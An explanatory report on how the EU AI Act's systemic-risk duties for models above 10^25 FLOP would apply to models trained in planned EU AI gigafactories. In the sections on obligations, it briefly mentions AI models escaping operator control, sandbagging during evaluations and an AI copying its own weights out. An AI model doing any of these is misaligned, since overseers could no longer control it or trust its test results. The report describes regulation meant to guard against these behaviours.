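# Frontier models from EU AI gigafactories and the AI Act's systemic-risk obligations

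## Two European policies for advanced AI, 2024 to mid-2025

The European Union has two policies for the largest artificial intelligence models. The AI Act, a law in force since 1 August 2024, places extra duties on whoever brings the most capable models to the European market. The EU also plans to use public money to co-finance a handful of very large computing centres, called AI gigafactories, so that developers can train such models in Europe. As of 6 December 2026 it has not selected any, so models from gigafactories are still hypothetical. The two policies have different purposes, but both depend on the amount of computation used to make a model.

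### Training compute

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly each time the output is wrong. This process consists of arithmetic on decimal numbers, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Working out 2.5 × 1.3 + 0.7 takes two FLOPs. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model.

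Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible working rate for the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A thousand of these chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. Reaching 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) would take them about 290 days, unless the developer used more chips.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, makes the same calculation for real models when it knows the hardware and training time. Otherwise it uses the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Many developers publish neither pair of figures, and Epoch AI then often infers the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Published figures for commercial models are therefore rough, and the true value for a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 may be above or below 10^25.

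Compute appeals to regulators because it can be counted early, before there is a finished model to test. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, that developers must allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know how much compute a model will take before its training is complete.

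### Why general-purpose models have rules of their own

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about AI systems, meaning finished applications with a purpose, and sorted them by risk. The final Act bans some uses, such as social scoring. Software that sifts job applications or decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk and must meet stricter requirements. Most systems pose limited or no risk, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

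This scheme was poorly suited to models that can do tasks as different as drafting contracts and debugging software. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes how lawmakers responded. The Commission had mostly had in mind narrow models, built for tasks such as classifying images, and asked little of their suppliers beyond cooperation. The member states' governments, who legislate through the Council, settled their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Parliament took longer, which gave it time to add duties for model developers to its own version by June 2023. The resulting law regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", in the words of *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

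The argument for regulating the model itself, rather than only the products built on it, is partly economic. A single model can underlie thousands of products, and the businesses that build them can't see much of how it works. Two days after the political deal on the Act, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that correcting an error once in the model is better than correcting it a thousand times in deployment, and that the developer can correct it most cheaply.

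Article 3 of the AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of downstream systems or applications, however the developer sells it. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The threshold is low by current standards. In its questions and answers, the Commission cites a passage of the Act saying that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general.

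Everyone who markets such a model must have some documentation and a copyright policy. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the many products that contain it. The Commission's examples are a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and an autonomous model that escapes its operators' control.

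High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the demonstrated capabilities of the best general-purpose models so far. This standard specifies no particular ability, such as writing malicious code, and it changes whenever the best models improve. A model can therefore be in the stricter class solely because it is at the frontier, before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

A relative standard is hard to apply on its own, so the legislators added a compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can challenge this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it may change the threshold as hardware and algorithms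 improve.

### Where 10^25 came from

The compute threshold was introduced late in the negotiations, during a dispute over binding rules for models. In November 2023, a few weeks before the last round of talks, Germany and France, with Italy's support, resisted such rules. According to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (2023), the governments wanted to spare their domestic AI companies. Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, offered a compromise on 28 November. That draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the presumption at 10^26, ten times the final figure. A second test would have covered any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, whatever its size.

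A widely read paper on frontier AI had already used the figure of 10^26 as an example in July 2023, and the American executive order on AI had adopted it for reporting duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Kutterer reports that the EU negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 before they settled on 10^25 in the deal of 8 December. Kutterer found it unclear how the lower figure related to the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" discussed in the July paper. The threshold seems to have been chosen to cover the leading models of the day rather than to mark where danger begins.

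Few models exceeded the 10^25 FLOP threshold at first. Hacker was sure only of OpenAI's GPT-4, and thought Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others might also exceed it. Epoch AI has since estimated that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the largest version of the first Gemini 5 × 10^25. If those estimates are roughly right, the Spanish draft's threshold of 10^26 would initially have classified no models as posing systemic risk. Hacker thought even 10^25 was too high and wanted 10^24, which would have included GPT-3.5 and the early versions of Anthropic's Claude. Hacker believed models of that size already posed safety and security risks too serious to leave to self-regulation.

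There was a more basic worry about using compute at all. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). But small models with better training data were already beating larger ones in 2023, and Kutterer expected any FLOP threshold to become less reliable for this reason. Growth in training compute also weakened the threshold, which had once picked out one or two models but by mid-2025 covered a good part of the industry. Epoch AI had by then identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and it estimated that the largest, xAI's Grok-3, had used 46 times that amount.

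### From AI factories to gigafactories

Hacker also complained that the December deal came without money. He argued that the EU should have announced billions of euros for computing, chips and talent alongside the rules, to avoid the kind of dependence it had just suffered in oil and gas. He saw no conflict between regulation and investment. One study put compliance costs at roughly 1% of development costs for models of around 10^24 FLOP, which he thought European developers could and should pay.

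Some funding followed within weeks. In January 2024 the Commission presented a package for AI start-ups, which included its *Boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024). The centrepiece of the package was the AI factory, which is mostly a public supercomputer. It offers start-ups, universities and public authorities computing time, data and technical help. The factories belong to the network of EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputing. EuroHPC chose seven consortia after a first call in 2024 and six more in March 2025, and the network later grew to 19. The EU and the member states together were to invest a total of €10 billion from 2021 to 2027.

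The AI factories are small by the standards of the leading American developers. The best-equipped have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the later legal basis for the gigafactories, describes the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The initiative aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. In *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the European Commission promised four sites with around 100,000 chips each, about four times as many as in an AI factory. Von der Leyen compared the scheme to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where many countries share equipment that none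 would build alone.

Most of the €200 billion to be "mobilised" was never going to be EU spending. According to Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the target included a €50 billion top-up through InvestAI, and the €20 billion for gigafactories came out of that. The gigafactory fund was to combine public and private money, with the EU's initial share coming from existing programmes and absorbing part of the risk for other investors. Split across four or five sites, the fund comes to €4 billion to €5 billion each.

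The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published on 9 April, raised the number of planned gigafactories to "up to 5" and the size of each to more than 100,000 advanced processors. The Commission invited consortia to express interest the same day, with the formal call due at the end of 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that a first gigafactory could be set up in 2026.

The Commission gave two main reasons. First, frontier models still need vast amounts of computing despite gains in efficiency, and Europe's public machines were too small for the next generation. Second, the EU lagged behind the United States and China in data centre capacity and relied heavily on infrastructure located in, and controlled by, "other regions of the world". In practice that largely means American cloud companies, though the plan does not name them.

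The evidence for a gap is strong. Only two of the 33 models on the Epoch AI list come from a developer based in the EU, the French company Mistral. How much a gigafactory would reduce the dependence is less certain. It would give European developers a large data centre in Europe, but not necessarily one with European chips. The European Commission could only hope that new demand would stimulate the design of chips in Europe and, "in due course", their manufacture there.

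In the same document the Commission counted the AI Act among Europe's advantages, as a single set of safety rules for one large market, while conceding that smaller firms needed help to comply. It has presented the Act and the computing programme as parts of one package ever since. Yet the two policies target almost the same models. Von der Leyen wanted gigafactories so that European scientists and companies could develop "the most advanced very large models", and Article 3 uses the most advanced models as the yardstick for high-impact capabilities. The EU is offering to pay for training on a scale that its own law treats as a sign of systemic risk, which is anything above 10^25 FLOP. The thousand chips in the example above needed about 290 days to reach that threshold, and a hundred thousand of them, all working on one model, would need about three.

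## What the AI Act requires of a model above 10^25 FLOP, as set out in July 2025

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider is roughly whoever puts a model on the EU market under its own name. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary set of measures for meeting the duties, written by independent experts. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July, explain which models and companies the duties cover. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It had not posted a later version of the guidelines by May 2026.

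Suppose, for example, that a European company plans to train a language model with 120 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words into which developers split text. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. An older model of the same size generated 4 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best quarter.

### Counting the compute

The company first checks whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. A model that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute it took. The 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a huge weather model trained in a gigafactory.

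The company must then estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from the bulk of its data. It may choose any sound method, and the European Commission describes two. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model produces its output and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. For the example, 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the company would instead calculate the operations in one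 full pass through the model and multiply by the number of passes.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reach. U is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. If the company used 4,000 H100 chips for 68 days, at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, the result would be about 9.3 × 10^24 operations. Every operation counts the same, whether it uses high-precision numbers or the shorter ones that make training faster.

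By either method, pre-training alone stays just under the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute, which the Commission takes to mean all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training. Suppose that adds 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating synthetic data also counts if the data is not publicly accessible, including data the company discarded, because it had to generate all 4 trillion tokens to find the good ones. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds nearly 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies. If the synthetic data had been publicly accessible, the company could have excluded the compute used to generate it, and the total would have been 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

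Compute used to test a finished model doesn't count toward the threshold, since testing doesn't make the model more capable. Compute used for failed experiments, or for research runs that only teach the staff something, doesn't count either. The most consequential exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a "parent" model, usually a larger one. The developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the parent. A small model could therefore have much of the ability of a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP and still be below the threshold.

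The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. In the example, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The margin hardly matters for the largest models because they exceed the threshold many times over.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the two weeks will often start before training does. In the notification, the provider gives its training compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that estimate.

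A company that estimates its model's training compute at below 10^25 FLOP must keep counting compute as it develops the model further. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats anything the same company does to it later as work on the same model. Enough extra training after release can therefore push a model over the threshold. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

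The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Its most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning it does not match the most advanced models. It would support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission then considers whether the evidence is "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. The example model's provider would seem to have a decent case, since Grok-3 had already used about 40 times as much compute.

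A provider cannot get an exemption by pointing to planned safeguards, such as training its model to refuse questions about weapons. The European Commission reasons that the underlying model still poses the risk, which someone must keep assessing and mitigating. This seems right, because users find ways around refusals and an exemption would remove the duty to check that the safeguards still work. The provider can, however, count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate risk.

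The extra duties still apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, the quality of its data, its benchmark results and its reach. The annex treats 10,000 business users, a figure from the Spanish draft of 2023, as a sign of wide reach. The power to designate models below the threshold is the main safeguard against the distillation problem, though it depends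 on the Commission noticing the model. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to notify the Commission, and may fine the provider for that failure.

### Four duties and ten commitments

Article 55 of the Act sets out four extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission lists them in its questions and answers on the guidelines:

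- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, wherever they arise in developing, selling or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

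These terms are too broad to tell a company how many tests are enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten commitments, which make up its Safety and Security chapter. This is the only one of the Code's three chapters reserved for models with systemic risk.

The company first writes a framework that describes how it will assess and manage risk for all its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. If it notified before pre-training, much of the safety planning is due before there is a model to test. The framework also includes an estimate of when the company will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a given amount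 of compute. It must do a full assessment before release.

Every full assessment must cover four risks: the model helping to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The company must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights or public health. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm.

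The testing rules are meant to prevent results that make a model look safer than it is. Testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, which may mean giving it tools or extra training. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

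The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability for each compulsory risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how those tiers keep the risk acceptable. It leaves a safety margin for errors, such as tests that missed a capability. If the risk is too high, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This restriction applies to further development as well as release, so the Code can in principle stop a training run.

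The weak point is that companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster that applies to all of them. A company that worries little about biological risk could choose a lenient tier and then meet it. The AI Office sees the criteria and the reasoning behind them and can challenge both, but only case by case. A fixed limit might also have been arbitrary, because there is so little agreement on how to measure these risks.

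Security has a more concrete minimum. The company must be able to withstand a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out. The minimum doesn't name state intelligence services, but companies must add any other attackers they expect. The required measures include encrypting the model's parameters, restricting access to the data centres that hold them, and running background checks on staff. A company that rents its computing has little control over locks and guards, so it needs the operator's cooperation, which would matter for models trained in a gigafactory.

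The Code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A European developer still catching up with the best downloadable models might therefore not have to take any security measures under the Code, even for a model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Reporting and responsibility

The company sets out the results of this work in a Model Report, which must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, justifies the decision to proceed, and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the tests themselves. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith,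 it can accept a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

The company must also settle who inside it is responsible. Samwald and colleagues divide the work into four roles:

| Role | Typical holder |
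|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board |
| Managing the risks themselves | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer |
| Assuring the board that the process works | An internal audit function |

The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products, since those jobs reward speed. Smaller companies may give the oversight role to one board member and may shorten their Model Reports. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for dividing up these roles, because this part of the commitment needed the most clarification.

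After release, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns of the model's involvement. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

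### Who signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

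A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the same duties. It must show by other means that it meets them and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares each of those measures with the Code. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

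The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments under the code of practice, and it may reduce a fine for those that have. Signing doesn't prove compliance, however. The code is meant to be temporary, until European technical standards are ready, and a company that follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

### Open-weight models

The Act exempts developers from some duties if they publish their model's parameters, or weights, under a licence that lets everyone use, modify and share the model freely, and if they make no money from access to it. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

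None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. Legislators granted them partly because open models help research and partly because publishing the weights already provides much transparency, which makes some paperwork redundant. But transparency doesn't make a model less able to help with an attack, and anyone who can inspect the model can also misuse it. Openness arguably makes some risks harder to manage, because users can remove safeguards by retraining the model and the developer can't take back downloaded copies. Samwald and colleagues therefore expect safeguards to suit the way a company releases its model, and they mention withholding the weights at first as one option. The duty to secure the weights ends once they are public, since they can no longer be stolen.

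### Powers and fines

Only the Commission enforces these rules, through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so most start-ups could be fined a larger share of their turnover than a large company could. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

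The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, refuses access to its model or ignores a required measure. It must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. Before being fined, the provider sees the preliminary findings and can respond to them. It can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

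These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In its guidelines, the European Commission also promised "particular consideration" to companies that were preparing their first model with systemic risk when the duties began to apply, so that they could still release it on time.

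## The gigafactory tender of 2026 and which models would cross the threshold

On 16 January 2026 the Council of the European Union, which consists of the member states' governments, adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/150. It gave the gigafactories a legal basis and lets EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, support them. By then, the AI Act's extra duties for models above 10^25 FLOP had applied for more than five months. The Council expected the next generation of frontier models to need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the best AI factories. The regulation mentions the AI Act in its first recital, but Article 12b, which governs the gigafactories, doesn't make access to them depend on complying with the Act.

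### What the EU is buying

Under Article 12b, a consortium of companies and other investors builds a gigafactory and pays to run it. The EU can contribute up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating countries must at least match that contribution. The regulation allowed the EU either to own part of the machines or to commit to buying computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC chose to buy time when it published the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. The EU gets access time in proportion to what it pays.

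EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the call into two lots, with the same chip numbers that EuroHPC had previewed in June:

| | Lot 1, medium-scale | Lot 2, large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Planned sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full scale | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

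The chip numbers are H100-equivalents. Bidders can propose larger sites, but they get no extra EU money for them and no extra points above 100,000 chips in Lot 1 or 200,000 in Lot 2.

Only the first phase has secure EU funding, about €1 billion for all seven sites. The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) contrasts the €1 billion with a headline investment figure of €30 billion. Each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so private investors would have to pay most of the cost. Eighteen member states, including France, Germany and Poland, have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

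EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for choosing the winners, who would then have 18 months to start operations. That would put the first openings in the second half of 2028, though EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives later deadlines for bids. A medium-scale site would start out hardly larger than JUPITER, the German supercomputer that has about 24,000 H100-equivalents and supports the most powerful AI factory. The big increase in scale would come in the second phase, which does not have secure funding.

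### Safety in the selection criteria

Article 12b(19) lists "quality of service, including security and trustworthiness" among the criteria for choosing a consortium. It includes no test of whether the models trained at a site are safe.

The tender's award criteria don't make training a model conditional on passing any check. Service quality, security and trustworthiness together are worth 15 of the 100 points in the technical evaluation, or 3% of the final score. Bidders earn those points for measures such as user support, cybersecurity, keeping core operations in the EU, and screening the people and companies who want access. Bidders must also show that the facility will comply with the AI Act. Another part of the score rewards bidders for offering customers "advanced AI guardrails", safety compliance tools and auditing tools, which could help a customer check a model.

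The outline of the model contract in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) has no such test either. Its checks are on who controls and uses the site. Operators would have to keep data in the EU and respect any American restrictions on the use of chips bought from the United States. A public governance body, with members from the Commission and the countries that help pay, would have to approve changes of ownership or strategic purpose, and any access by foreign entities that raised security concerns.

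There is a reasonable case for leaving model safety out of the tender. EuroHPC is choosing builders of data centres years before anyone knows which models customers will train there, and a second safety regulator could duplicate the AI Office's work. But EuroHPC's Governing Board has yet to set the conditions for using the EU's access time, and it could require developers to prove that they have notified the Commission before starting a training run large enough to cross the threshold. This modest condition would not require EuroHPC to test any models itself.

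### How quickly a gigafactory reaches 10^25

At 50% utilisation, the figure used in the Commission's guidelines, one H100 performs about 495 trillion useful operations a second, somewhat more than the 400 trillion in the first example above. Dividing 10^25 by the chips' combined speed gives the time needed to reach the threshold. The table also includes 10^26, the threshold in the Spanish draft of 2023.

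| H100s working on one model | Example | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A start-up renting time | 234 | 2,340 |
| 17,000 | 17% of a full large site | 14 | 138 |
| 25,000 | A medium site, first phase | 9.4 | 94 |
| 40,000 | A large site, first phase | 5.9 | 59 |
| 75,000 | A medium site at full scale | 3.1 | 31 |
| 100,000 | A large site at full scale | 2.3 | 23 |

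These times are approximate because the tender's H100-equivalent is a weighted index of performance. EuroHPC JU gives 60% of the weight to arithmetic with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, where newer chips have improved the most. A site with these chips may therefore train more slowly with 16-bit numbers than the table implies. Even if every time doubled, the smallest gigafactory would reach 10^25 in under three weeks.

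A developer would probably keep training past the threshold. A 90-day run on all 100,000 chips of a large gigafactory would use about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 38 times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 46 times the threshold to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025, years before such a run could take place. The gigafactory's model would probably be better than Grok-3 because training methods have improved, but the sites' scale alone seems unlikely to put Europe at the frontier.

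Few customers will have a whole site to themselves, so chip-hours are a more useful measure. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. At €2.50 an hour, a price from one of the tender's worked examples, this would cost about €14 million. Finishing in 90 days would require about 2,600 chips.

The EU's share may be much smaller than 17,000 chips at first. The 17% is a ceiling, and the money must also cover services such as software and support. EuroHPC divides the services into layers. The first two give developers hardware and tools to train models, while the third offers ready-to-use models, mainly for public administrations and small firms. The third layer initially gets 40% of the public access time in a large gigafactory and 50% in a medium one.

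Suppose the EU pays the example prices of €2.50 per chip-hour for the first two layers and €3.50 for the third, and the chips are H100s. Its €200 million for the first phase of a large site would buy about 69 million chip-hours over five years, equivalent to roughly 1,600 chips running all the time. About 41 million of those hours would be available for training, enough for seven models that just reach the 10^25 threshold. Newer chips should do more computation per euro, so the number of models could be higher. The EU can also concentrate its hours, because operators must try, on a "best-efforts basis", to provide a single undivided block of computing when the public buyers need one for very large training runs.

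The threshold would therefore cover any developer that trains a general-purpose model on most of a gigafactory for more than a few days, and probably any project that uses the EU's computing time to attempt a frontier model. It would not cover most start-ups. A start-up with 1,000 chips for 90 days could reach only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 7% of the threshold. Companies that lightly adapt existing models, only run them, or train specialised scientific models would not normally be covered either.

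### Who would be the provider

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider that markets the model in the EU under its own name, wherever the model was trained. A model trained in a French gigafactory is therefore not covered if it is sold only in the United States.

A start-up that rents time in a gigafactory to train a model and then releases it is the model's provider. The gigafactory's operator supplies chips, electricity and perhaps engineering help, but it doesn't put the model on the market. If the operator hosts the start-up's model among its ready-to-use services, the start-up normally remains the provider, just as it would if it uploaded the model to an online repository. The operator would be a provider if it trained a model, or paid someone else to train one, and sold it under its own name.

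An open model built by several organisations is less straightforward. Article 12b(11) lets the EU give free access time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" and win an EU-wide competition organised by EuroHPC. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Suppose three universities and two companies win time for a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula for dense models, so they would have to notify the Commission.

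According to the Commission's guidelines, the provider in such a case is usually the project's coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Neither EuroHPC nor the gigafactory's owners become the provider by donating or supplying computing time. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a project whose funding requires it to supply businesses would struggle to rely on that exemption. Publishing the weights would not help either, because the open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. The partners would do well to settle who is responsible before they start training, because a research project may end after three or four years, and someone must still report incidents and keep the risk assessment up to date while the model is on the market.

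The third case is an American company that becomes an anchor customer, a large buyer whose long-term contract helps to finance the site. EuroHPC JU allows anchor customers, including the big American cloud companies, to run their part of the capacity largely as they like and exempts their services from the tender's general sovereignty conditions. The exemption does not extend to the AI Act. If the company trains a model there and sells it in the EU, it is the provider and has the same duties as a European one. If it rents the capacity to another developer, that developer is the provider. The operator must still ensure that end users are screened across the whole site, including the anchor customer's part.

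Finally, under the guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the open model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A bank that fine-tuned it with 10^23 FLOP would use less than 1% of that amount. A company that continued training it on 10,000 H100s would exceed that amount after about 28 days, and would then itself have to meet the duties for a model with systemic risk.

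If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier can't know or estimate its compute, the guidelines instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is about 78 days of computing on 1,000 chips, which even a fairly small gigafactory customer could run.

The one-third rule spares thousands of ordinary businesses from becoming providers, but it gives odd results for very large models. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, another firm could add 1.6 × 10^26 without reaching the one-third threshold, even though that is 16 times the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk for a new model. Removing a model's safeguards can take so little compute that it also falls below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that either change is significant, but a firm relying on the arithmetic alone would assume it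 had no provider duties.

### Why the operator still matters

The operator is normally not the provider, but the provider needs the operator's help to meet the duty to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. During training, the model's weights are on the operator's machines, and the operator's staff control the building and much of the software.

The tender covers part of this by requiring operators to protect the sites physically, prevent unauthorised access to data at infrastructure level, and have qualified staff in the EU perform critical functions. For sensitive work, such as research with military uses, operators must add stronger measures and follow NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. But EuroHPC JU doesn't list training a model above 10^25 FLOP as an example of sensitive work. The provider should therefore negotiate the protections it needs, such as background checks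 and access logs, before it moves its weights to the site. If the operator fails to deliver them, the AI Office will still hold the provider responsible under the Act.

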